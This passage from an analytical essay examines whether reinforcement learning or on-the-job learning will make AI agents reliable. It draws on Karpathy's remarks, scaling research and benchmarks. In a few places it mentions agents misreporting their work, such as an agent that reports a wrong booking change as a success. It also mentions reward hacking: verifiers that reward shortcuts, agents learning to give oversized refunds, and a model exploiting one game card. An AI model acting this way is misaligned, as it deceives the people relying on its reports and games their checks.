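Karpathy's tone changed about two months after the interview. On 26 December he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, according to 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026). In the same post, quoted in Futurum's *Karpathy’s Thread Signals AI-Driven Development Breakpoint*, he thought he could be ten times as powerful if he combined the new tools properly, but still called them "stochastic, fallible". In January, The Decoder reports, he judged that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". By February he was writing that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post reproduced by Willison (2026). He had gone from writing 80% of his code himself to delegating 80% of it, according to Ma (2026) in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*.

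He was still critical of agents in a March interview on the podcast No Priors, which Versolexis transcribed. He said that the whole arrangement still "doesn't fully work", and that using an agent was like talking to a brilliant doctoral student and a ten-year-old at once. He let an agent run the lights, heating and pool at his house, but didn't give it his email or calendar, mainly because he worried about security and privacy.

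The following month, Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, recalled that in December he could no longer remember when he had last corrected an agent's code. The same summary describes a bug in one of his projects, where an agent matched payments to user accounts by email address. That fails whenever a customer pays with one address and logs in with another. He still expected professional engineers to supervise agents and inspect what they wrote.

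These statements fit the exemption he had made in October better than his remark that agents just don't work. They mostly describe coding in which a capable programmer is on hand and errors are easy to fix. Karpathy doesn't appear to have given a new figure to replace his estimate of a decade, either for agents that could stand in for an employee or for the remaining nines of reliability. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported that he joined the company's pre-training team in May. The job gives him a stake in the answer, but he had changed his mind about coding agents before he took it.

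Optimists reply that the shift took months. Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) describes an April 2026 event at which the investment firm's Sonya Huang declared 2026 the year of agents after all. Karpathy, one of the best-informed sceptics, went from "they just don't work" to delegating most of his code within a few months, so optimists argue that a decade begins to look like a poor guess. He credited the change to the latest models, and new models can remove many kinds of failure at once without anyone patching each of them.

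Karpathy gave no figures, so it is unclear how much the failure rate fell. Because errors compound over a long task, a steady improvement could feel sudden when it makes delegating worthwhile. Even so, gaining one nine in a year would be about twice Tesla's pace.

Agents may also speed up the work that each nine requires. Karpathy said on the No Priors podcast that he had left an agent overnight to improve the training of a small language model, and that it found settings he had missed when tuning the setup by hand. He thought the method suited work with easily measured results, and little else. He complained that models that can work on a program for hours still tell the same joke about scientists not trusting atoms that they told three or four years earlier, because nobody trains them to be funnier. On this account, how fast the remaining errors disappear depends on how much ordinary work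 developers can turn into tasks that a program can score.

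## The view that scaled reinforcement learning will close the gap quickly

Optimists think developers can turn much ordinary work into tasks that a program can score, and that training on those tasks will remove many failures at once. The method is agentic reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts multi-step tasks, a verifier scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model to favour the ones that scored well. If it works as they hope, the failure rate will keep falling as developers add tasks and computing power, without anyone having to fix each fault by hand.

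### How a model learns from its own attempts

Developers first build a task environment with working software, a starting state, an instruction and a verifier. For an airline agent, these could be a simulated booking system, a database of invented passengers, a request to move one of them to a later flight, and a program that checks the database afterwards.

The model then attempts the same task several times. Its choices are partly random, so the attempts differ. The verifier gives each one a score, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the training program works out how each attempt did compared with its group. In the widely used method that Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, took as their starting point, the result is called the advantage:

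advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. An update then changes the model's parameters slightly, making the actions in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. The cycle repeats with other tasks for thousands of updates.

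Occasional success becomes regular because successful attempts tend to have something in common. If the agent read the fare rules in most of its successes and skipped them in most of its failures, the update makes reading the rules more likely. The next group of attempts may contain six successes instead of four, even if nobody has identified skipping the rules as the problem.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this narrowing by comparing a 14-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Each version answered 240 questions 16 times. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. On one programming question, the original model used three approaches across its 16 responses, and the trained model used the same approach in all 16.

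In many of their tests, training made the model more likely to succeed on a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts, presumably because the narrowing had suppressed rare strategies that some problems required. This helps a company that wants every customer served correctly but hurts a researcher who can check a thousand attempts and keep the best. Training sometimes improved both success rates. On a puzzle called BoxNet, the rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% for a single attempt and from 34% to 51% for at least one success in 1,024.

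The same process can teach an agent to recover from errors. Suppose the agent changes the wrong booking in two attempts. In one, it rereads the record, notices the mistake and reverses the change. In the other, it reports success. Only the first attempt passes, so training makes the agent more likely to reread records and reverse its mistakes. A model trained only to imitate flawless demonstrations gets no examples of recovery. The training signal is crude, though, because every action in a passing attempt gets the same credit, including the original mistake.

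### Why failures might disappear in bulk

Developers can turn each failure into a training task. To fix the payment bug in Karpathy's project, a developer could build an environment where customers use two email addresses, add a few hundred variations and train the model on them. The correction would reach every copy of the model at once. It might also prevent related mistakes that nobody has reported, in which case the long tail of errors could disappear much faster than Hutter's toy model implies.

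Developers can also produce environments in bulk without waiting for failures. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Apple had a language model write 64 simulated apps with more than 10,000 functions for agents to call. The model then wrote tasks for each app, each with a starting database, a verifier and a program that solves the task. The pipeline discarded any task whose verifier reported success before any work was done, or failure after the solving program had run. It produced 458,752 tasks.

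The team found that as the number of tasks grows, adding new tools and databases becomes more valuable than adding more tasks for the same tools. To test this, they trained 849 models to imitate successful runs, because reinforcement learning would have cost too much to repeat so often. The finding may therefore not carry over exactly to reinforcement learning.

Such environments are cheap. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at about $4 per synthetic environment and about 18 cents per synthetic task, so a million tasks would cost about $180,000. A realistic copy of a company's systems would cost far more, but developers would have to build it only once.

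The most impressive results come from work that a program can check easily. According to *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, the best models can rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in the language Rust within a week, or replicate whole programs that took years to create. Agents can test each piece of the new program against the original and keep correcting it until the two match. These results are strong evidence of what agents can do when they can retry against a trustworthy check, but weaker evidence about reliability, because agents that often fail along the way can still produce a working program.

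Few jobs are so easy to check, and agents do less well on open-ended research. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gives the standard explanation, which is that this kind of training favours tasks where good and bad outputs are easy to tell apart.

### Returns to more training

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) measuring how reinforcement learning pays off. Most of their experiments used a small model with 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems with checkable answers, and they tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back. The success rate *R* followed an S-curve as the amount of computing *C* increased:

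*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*).

Here *R*₀ is the starting success rate, *A* is the ceiling, *C*ₘ is the amount of computing that yields half of the possible gain, and *B* sets the steepness. In the largest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly forecast the success rate over the next 50,000.

The best recipe had a ceiling of 61%. Far along the curve, the distance below the ceiling shrinks roughly as *C*^(−*B*). *B* was about 2 for that recipe, so cutting the distance tenfold takes only about 3.2 times as much computing. But even at the ceiling, 39% of attempts fail, and more computing doesn't reduce that share. This is the floor model, and taken at face value it implies that more training won't eliminate the last percent of failures.

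However, this floor on errors depends on the model and training recipe. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised an earlier recipe's performance ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer reasoning also raised the ceiling, and a larger model overtook the small one with a sixth of the training. Many of the failures were probably on problems too hard for a small model, which shows limited capability rather than unreliability.

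The fits are also too imprecise to distinguish between high success rates. Khatri and colleagues repeated a run three times and estimated the ceiling's margin of error at two percentage points. A ceiling of 98% would look about the same as one of 99.9%, although it means twenty times as many failures.

AI companies have published straighter training curves. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that pass@1 and pass@16 on the training tasks both grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, and that accuracy on unseen tasks also rose smoothly. The company concludes that training made the model more reliable without making its reasoning less varied. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes similar gains over thousands of steps, including on agentic coding. A trend like this adds a fixed number of percentage points for every tenfold increase in training,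 so it must slow before it reaches 100%. It is good evidence that more training still helps, but it can't show how quickly the last errors will disappear.

Cheng and colleagues tested how soon improvement levels off. They fitted both an S-curve and a straight line to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued the runs to step 350, almost doubling the compute. The run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, but the run trained on both mathematics and code flattened as the S-curve predicted. Steady improvement early in a run is therefore poor evidence that no ceiling is near.

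Most of this research concerns questions with a single answer, but He et al. studied agents that use tools and asked which training ingredients developers should add more of. They measured −log(success rate), which is almost equal to the failure rate when success is common, and fitted a power law with a floor for each ingredient. The exponent was 0.44 for new worlds, such as a different app or code repository, about 0.26 for new tasks, and only 0.11 for more attempts at the same tasks.

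If the error had no floor, cutting an ingredient's contribution to it tenfold would take about 190 times as many environments, 7,000 times as many tasks, or more than a billion times as many attempts per task. He and colleagues stand by the order of the exponents but not their exact values, and their agents succeeded only about half the time, so these multiples are a long extrapolation. The order matters more than the values, because more practice on the same material does little and even new tasks add almost nothing if there are too few environments. In one comparison, spreading 64 environments over eight code repositories instead of one raised success on unseen repositories from 18% to 26%.

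### What another nine might cost

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) estimates how much leading companies gain from scaling reinforcement learning, using charts released by OpenAI. On competition mathematics, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much, whereas letting the finished model reason for 100 times as long typically achieved the same gain. Ord estimated that an improvement as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

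These figures cover the straight stretch in the middle of the range, which Ord takes to be the centre of an S-curve. If that curve is logistic and tops out at 100%, we can extend the figures to higher success rates. The odds of success are 1 to 4 at 20% and 4 to 1 at 80%, so 10,000 times the training multiplies the odds by 16, which means they double with each tenfold increase. At high success rates, adding one more nine means multiplying the odds by about ten, which would take around 2,100 times as much training. If the effective amount of training grew fourfold a year, the rate that Forethought's figures imply for a fixed budget, each nine would take about five and a half years, more than twice as long as Karpathy's team took at Tesla.

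This calculation is the most damaging one for the optimistic view, but it depends heavily on the shape of the curve and on one mathematics test that o1 and o3 took. The slope can also vary. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a fourfold increase in computing raised the gain from one-fifth to four-fifths of its maximum, whereas Ord's line would require a 10,000-fold increase to go from 20% to 80%.

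Ord's comparison may also undervalue reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that longer reasoning is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already do, but adds that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that no amount of reasoning would have solved before. Reliability, however, concerns tasks the model can already do some of the time. On those, extra reasoning or a second check may add a nine of reliability more cheaply than further training, although the user pays for it on every run.

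### When almost every attempt succeeds

Reinforcement learning of this kind depends on differences between the scores in a group of attempts. If all 16 attempts succeed, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. When each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, this happens with probability *p*¹⁶.

| Success rate | Groups of 16 with no failure | Average attempts per group that contains a failure |
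|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 20 |
| 99% | 85% | 108 |
| 99.9% | 98% | about 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | about 10,000 |

Beyond 99% reliability, each additional nine makes useful training groups, those with both successful and failed attempts, about ten times as rare. Longer tasks don't solve this problem, because they make failures more common per attempt but not per hour of computing.

A simple model shows what this does to the speed of learning. Suppose an agent chooses a sound method with probability *p* and a faulty one otherwise, and a single parameter governs the choice. The average update to that parameter is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), and so is the effect on *p* of changing it. In suitable units of training time *t*, this gives

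d*p*/d*t* = *p*²(1 − *p*)².

Progress is slow when success is rare, fastest at a 50% success rate, and slow again near 100%. Near 100%, the failure rate *q* = 1 − *p* follows d*q*/d*t* ≈ −*q*², so it falls as 1/*t*. Going from 99% to 99.9% therefore takes ten times as much training as going from 90% to 99%. Dividing by the standard deviation, as the advantage formula does, increases the effect of a lone failure on the update, but with groups of a fixed size the failure rate still falls as 1/*t*.

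So even with a perfect verifier and a single kind of mistake, the error rate falls as a power law with random practice. An exponent of 1 is much better than the 1/2 or 1/3 of a typical long tail, but each extra nine of reliability still takes ten times as much practice as the last. Optimists have three replies, all of which amount to practising less randomly.

The simplest approach is to select hard tasks. Khatri and colleagues dropped groups in which every score was the same, and permanently retired any problem that the model had solved at least 90% of the time. Both changes raised the ceiling. This is a sensible way to raise an average score, but the model stops training on a task at about 90% reliability, so any further improvement on it, to 99% or 99.9%, has to come from training on other tasks.

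Selecting training tasks can work better if failures cluster. An agent might fail on one request in 1,000 overall, but on half of the requests from customers with two accounts, which make up one request in 500. If developers train it on those requests alone, almost every group of attempts will include both successes and failures, so the training signal will be as strong as ever. METR's repeated runs tend to succeed or fail together, which suggests that failures often cluster. If an agent instead fails at random on tasks of every kind, developers have no such set of requests to select and would do better to improve how the agent checks its work.

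Developers can also generate rare cases before customers encounter them. Apple's pipeline let them fill the databases with distracting records, which helped more as the training data grew. But generated cases are limited to those that the designers think of or the model produces. Apple's tasks each involved a single app, had unambiguous instructions, and never required the agent to ask the user anything. Many rare failures in real offices probably come from conditions these tasks leave out.

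Synthetic data can also do harm. He and colleagues mixed it with real data in different proportions and measured how much it took for success to fall 5% below that of training on real data alone. It took about 9 synthetic items per real one for environments, about 3 for tasks, and 1.4 for recorded attempts. They argue that the ratios differ because running code checks a synthetic environment at every step, whereas a model's own recorded attempts repeat its biases. A company with little real data therefore can't make up for the shortage indefinitely with synthetic data.

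Logs of real use avoid this difficulty. An agent that handles a million requests a day with 99.9% reliability fails 1,000 times a day, under the conditions that matter, and the company doesn't have to pay for a million practice attempts to find those failures. The number of logged failures also grows with the number of customers. But the failures are hard to recognise, because a live request has no verifier and the agent may report success. Someone has to notice the complaint, work out what should have happened and rebuild the situation as a training environment. That is close to the patching Karpathy described at Tesla, though agents can now do part of the work.

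All three replies depend on an accurate verifier, and the more reliable the agent is, the more accurate the verifier must be. If a verifier wrongly fails 1% of good runs and the agent succeeds 90% of the time, more than nine in ten reported failures are real. When the agent succeeds 99.9% of the time, false alarms outnumber real failures ten to one, and training mostly pushes the agent away from things it did correctly. A verifier that wrongly passes bad runs rewards shortcuts instead. Mathematics and some programming have verifiers good enough to train agents to several nines of reliability, so the gap is most likely to close quickly there.

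### How the forecast has fared

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had thought it plausible that scaled-up reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress in 2025, especially on easily verified programming tasks. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published by Redwood that August, he concluded that it hadn't. Progress had probably been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but large increases in reinforcement learning "didn't involve any very large jumps". He lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%.

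He reversed himself eight months later. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he wrote that several models in a row had exceeded his expectations, and put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. Agents coordinated by his own software had completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on programming projects, although the code was poor and had bugs.

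Greenblatt's explanation supports part of the optimistic case. When a task is easy to verify, companies can train on it directly, and the agent can write its own tests and keep working until they pass, so mistakes rarely ruin the result. He expected that by the end of 2026 agents would succeed half the time on such tasks even if they took a person years, but would reach 90% success only on those that took something like hours or days. Agents could therefore improve quickly at the 50% level and still take a long time to reach 99% or higher.

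He also found that agents' judgment was improving more slowly than their general ability to act, and suspected that judgment doesn't carry over well from one field to another. If so, training in one field will remove fewer errors in another than optimists hope. He thought poor incentives in training, such as rewards for shortcuts, might explain some behaviour that looks like stupidity.

It is hard to tell how much of the progress came from reinforcement learning. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that the longest successes came more from how easily those projects split into small pieces. If so, agents would do worse on work that a company couldn't give to a giant team of people who each know little about the whole. Greenblatt himself mentions better coordination software, and he expected a large increase in computing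 for 2026, mostly for pre-training, the earlier phase in which a model learns to predict text.

Other forecasters were also too cautious. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that by the end of the year agents would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about 12 hours on this measure, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks in December. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra revisited a prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, and found the outcome more ambiguous than it first seemed.

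Cotra's March article notes that METR's tests included 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Reinforcement learning should work best on tasks like the other ten, because groups of attempts at them contain both successes and failures. Solving those ten reliably would be a large practical gain, and it could plausibly happen fast. But it would be little evidence about how quickly reliability could rise from 99% to 99.9%, because at that level almost every group contains only successes.

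### Reinforcement learning's share of computing

Some of the recent speed of improvement may be temporary. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of the cost of training, so companies could increase it many times over without adding much to their total spending. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, 3.75% of the computing used for its pre-training. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3.

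Ord illustrates why scaling reinforcement learning can't stay cheap. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost of training by about 9%, from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 to 11 times the cost of pre-training. Each further tenfold increase multiplies the total by almost ten. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached the point of equal cost in July 2025. Ord expected the other leading companies to get at most one more cheap tenfold increase.

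The arithmetic is sound, and it rules out a forecast that extends the growth of 2024 and 2025. Progress could still continue, because companies can get more from each unit of training by using better verifiers, more varied environments and stronger pre-trained models. The measured gains are modest so far. He et al. made training up to 1.7 times as efficient by using fewer repeated attempts and more new environments and tasks. By comparison, extending Ord's estimate suggests that another nine of reliability might take 2,100 times as much training.

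Progress sped up in early 2026, after Ord's warning, and this counts against any prediction of an immediate slowdown. But companies may still have been able to increase reinforcement learning tenfold at little cost, and pre-training was growing again. The optimistic view will face a harder test once reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total computing. Failure rates will then keep falling at the same pace only if each new environment removes more failures than the last, or if deployed agents supply the rare cases that developers can't invent.

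## The view that agents stay unreliable until they can learn on the job

Deployed agents run into rare cases that no developer thought of, but they usually learn nothing lasting from them. Patel (2025), the podcaster who interviewed Karpathy, argues in his June essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that this is the main thing stopping agents from doing the work of employees. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that could do almost all office work. Karpathy similarly complained that agents can't remember what people tell them.

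### What months of correction teach

Patel spent more than a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast that used language models to tidy up transcripts, choose clips to post and help write essays. He rated the results five out of ten. A new human editor might do no better in the first week, but his editors became very good because they noticed small things, thought about what the audience liked and changed how they worked. A deployed model starts every session with the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, so after six months of corrections it is no better than on its first day.

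Users can write better instructions, but Patel doubts that this replaces practice. In his analogy, a saxophone teacher sends each pupil away after the first mistake and gives written notes to the next, who has never played, and nobody learns the instrument however good the notes become.

Models learn within a session. When Patel co-writes an essay with one, its first few paragraphs are bad, so he rewrites them and shows it his version. Its suggestions then improve, but the improvement is lost when the session ends. On-the-job learning, also called continual learning, would preserve it.

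Part of Patel's argument is a complaint about quality rather than reliability, since a model that writes an equally dull summary every time is still consistent. The argument applies to reliability when a workplace has a definite right answer that an outsider couldn't guess, because an agent will then make the same mistake every time the case comes up, no matter how capable it is.

### Errors that are common at only one employer

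Suppose a wholesaler ships one old customer's orders from its second warehouse, and those orders make up 2% of the requests it gives an agent. A new employee would get this wrong once, and a colleague would explain. An agent that keeps no record of the correction would get about 20 of 1,000 requests wrong.

If the wholesaler accounts for one in 100,000 of the requests that the developer's agents handle, this failure occurs about once in 5 million requests worldwide and would hardly appear in central training data. But if 100,000 employers of that size each have one such rule, agents fail on 2% of all requests, through a long tail of failures that are each common in one office but very rare worldwide.

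In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) recounts a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher answered that developers could easily train a model for that. Patel argues that each laboratory prepares slides differently, and that it would not be worthwhile to build one training pipeline for this task and another for the same laboratory's next small task.

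A developer whose agents handle 50 million requests a day would see the warehouse case ten times a day, so volume is not the main obstacle. To train on it, the developer would have to recognise the failure, have permission to use the data, and know the right answer. The right answer can also differ between customers, since another wholesaler may send everything from its first warehouse. A single set of weights can't follow both rules unless the agent has information about which one applies. Without that information, central training can't reduce the error rate below a certain level.

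However, local errors are easier to find than random ones because they recur, and someone can write down the warehouse rule in one line. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of a job people can write down.

### Giving the agent a record to read

Most current remedies change what the model reads rather than its weights. The simplest is a long context. The context is everything the model can take into account at once, including its instructions, documents and the session history. In leading models it now holds about a million tokens, or word fragments. If yesterday's correction is still in the context, the model can apply it today. But a long history costs more to process, and the model has to find an old correction among a lot of irrelevant text.

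When the context fills up, agent software usually replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. Patel found that Anthropic's Claude Code often reversed an optimisation that he and the agent had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

With memory files, the agent writes notes and reads them at the start of later sessions. Retrieval, which suits larger collections, searches past notes or sessions for those that resemble the current task and adds only those to the context. The agent benefits from a lesson only if the search finds it. A note filed under "second warehouse" may not turn up for an order that mentions only the customer's name.

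In December 2025 Patel predicted that in 2026 AI companies would release something they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress. He thought human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, from September 2026, describes such a step in Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI acknowledges that each time Codex compacts its context, it can lose details about why a fix failed. Astra can keep notes when its context fills up, and can search its earlier contexts for anything the notes omit. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental feature that would soon become the default. The feature addresses Patel's complaint about lost reasons, but the examples are long debugging and rewriting sessions, which are much shorter than six months in a job.

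Giving an agent more tools or instructions can also make it worse. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* tests agents on 802 tasks in 17 sequences while their set of tools, written skills and specialist helper agents grows. Agents sometimes failed tasks they had previously solved because they had more options. In the worst case, the measured change in performance on earlier tasks was −34.7%, even though the model's weights did not change. A company that gives its agent a new page of instructions after every mistake could have a similar problem.

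### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A customer could supply a month of drafts with its editors' corrections, and training would make the model more likely to produce the corrected versions. This can teach the model habits that are hard to describe, and it takes up no space in the context. But it usually needs many examples, and a new correction has no effect until the next training run.

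Reinforcement learning from live use would score the agent's real work and favour the behaviour that scored well. The score could depend, for instance, on whether the customer accepted the work, edited it or complained. Such scores are much less trustworthy than a verifier's. A customer who receives too large a refund is unlikely to complain, so the agent could learn to give refunds that are too large.

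Greenblatt, who replied to Patel's essay, thinks people learn at work in much the same way, by noticing whether something went well or badly and adjusting. In his view, AI systems judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example, but these differences are a matter of degree and are shrinking. He guessed that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcast problems, and that nobody had yet made this into an easy-to-use product.

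Every change to the weights risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. It happens because the same weights serve many tasks. Let *g*(new) be the gradient of the error on the new material, meaning the direction in which changing the weights increases that error fastest, and let *g*(old) be the same for an old task. A small training step of size *η* moves the weights against *g*(new), so the error on the old task changes by approximately

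−*η* *g*(old) · *g*(new).

If the gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and performance on the old task improves too, but if they point in opposing directions, performance on the old task gets worse. Training on new material alone does nothing to correct this. To counter it, developers can mix old examples into the new ones, penalise changes to weights that matter for old tasks, or freeze the model and train a small add-on, called an adapter, for each customer. Removing the adapter restores the original model, but the adapter can still interfere with other skills while it is in use.

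Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more confident. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* podcast episode, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm that resets a few little-used units so that a network can keep learning. Sutton and Javed have founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. They argue that an agent must keep updating its approximations because the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator. This argument supports Patel's diagnosis, but a large deployed model that kept its old skills through months of updates would be better evidence that forgetting is curable.

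Frequent updates are also hard to test. To be 95% sure that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a developer needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. That is manageable for one model released every few months. If 1,000 customers each have their own weights and update them daily, the developer needs about 3 million attempts a day. A smaller test would catch a sharp decline in a common skill but miss a new error that occurs once in 1,000 requests. Dangerous abilities would also be harder to rule out before release, because an agent could acquire them later.

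Keeping customers' data separate is also hard. If all their data trains one set of weights, an agent might reveal one company's confidential prices to a competitor. An administrator can delete a line from a memory file, but can't easily remove a fact spread across billions of weights. Training a separate adapter for each customer protects the data but stops customers from benefiting from each other's corrections. Copies of an agent would then lose much of their ability to share what they learn, which Patel considers one of the key advantages of future AI workers.

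### Whether agents improve with practice

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains six tests that come close to Patel's workplace. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database that stores prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for some other goods. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the test renames the tables and reformats the columns, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The other five range from sales forecasting to poker.

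Every system did each test twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every question. The main measure is

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it gained 15 of the 60 points it was missing. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, gained 25.4%. This doesn't mean that a human would have learned four times as much, because the maximum is a perfect score, not a typical person's.

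Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. Their results for a single model, GPT-5.4, are less clear-cut.

| How GPT-5.4 kept its experience | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, which retrieves relevant memories | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Codex, which compacts its context | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE, which maintains a "playbook" of lessons | 8.6% | $62.80 |
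| Notepad that the model updates itself | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Retrieval did as well as the full history, whose score had a margin of error of nine points. The playbook and the notepad did worse, so the written lessons left out something useful in the raw record. Agents often kept early mistaken beliefs even when feedback contradicted them. Agents clearly improved at sales forecasting and radio monitoring, but the best system barely improved at poker or at working in an unfamiliar codebase. None of the systems changed its weights, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning would have done better.

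In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), three leading models played the opening of *Earthborne Rangers* up to 30 times. They could take notes, and only the last fifth of their games counted. Their scores stayed flat, far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that an expert achieved. They also kept making the same tactical mistake. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points of "fatigue", the game's version of damage, per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. A strategy guide with an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, which fits Patel's saxophone story. A later guide with more explicit steps helped more.

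Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* (2026) measures how much practice helps agents by comparing runs of ten games with runs of two. In July, the difference was near zero or negative. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten games than with two, and other leading models achieved two or three more. Benjamin Ou of Epoch AI then reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improved substantially over ten games. These agents could learn only through their notes and summaries, so practice can produce lasting improvement even when a model's weights are fixed.

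The game is weaker evidence about dependability. Each score is the better of two final games, so it is closer to pass@2 (at least one success in two attempts) than to pass^2 (success in both). A high score can also come from one discovery. GPT-6 Astra's score rose sharply when the model learned to exploit a single powerful card, which Epoch AI then banned.

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* measures how agents learn during very long runs on realistic tasks. It finds that newer models learn faster, with the speed of learning doubling about every three months. Within a run, average performance follows an S-curve against the logarithm of time, so later gains take much longer than earlier ones. An agent might learn most of a job quickly and still need a very long time to learn its rarest cases.

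### Are better notes enough?

People who think so can point to how quickly models now learn within a session. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to solve unfamiliar environments. A model that can work out new rules that quickly may only need a good record of them. Miessler, in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, argues more bluntly that the limitations Patel describes exist only for people who don't use the technology fully. His claim is hard to test, because one can always blame the user for a failure, but the board game results do show that newer models can make much better use of the same notebook.

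Notes should work best for rules like the warehouse one. They are less promising for an editor's taste or a biologist's eye, although a model can also study examples in its context. The case for notes would be much weaker if agents repeated errors even with the relevant correction in their context, or if their improvement levelled off well short of a human colleague's while their notes kept growing. If the failure rate of an agent with fixed weights fell as fast as a new employee's over six months at one employer, that would be strong evidence against Patel's view.

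### Retraining everyone's agent at once

Developers could instead collect corrections from all their customers and retrain the shared model often. One of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied to Patel that companies might fine-tune their models weekly and eventually daily, using more and more data from real jobs. He gave even odds of flexible on-the-job learning by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then. Patel gave even odds of it by 2032.

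Pooling works well for errors that many employers share, such as misreading a confusing menu in a common payroll program. It can't teach one model conflicting rules from two warehouses, but it could teach agents to ask about local rules, write them down and check them before acting. That might remove many local errors without training on each one.

Patel argues that the companies' own spending is evidence against them, because paying for training environments that teach models to use browsers and spreadsheets would be pointless if models could soon learn these skills at work. That doesn't quite follow, because teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools but replies that most jobs depend on company-specific knowledge.

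An employer could test whether central retraining can replace learning on the job by counting its agent's mistakes with common software separately from its mistakes about the employer's own rules. If successive models cut the software mistakes tenfold but barely reduced the mistakes about rules, retraining would not be replacing learning on the job. If both fell at the same pace without the agent keeping any record of what it learned in that workplace, Patel would be wrong to expect workplace-specific errors to outlast the others.

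## The view that work will be rearranged around agents' errors

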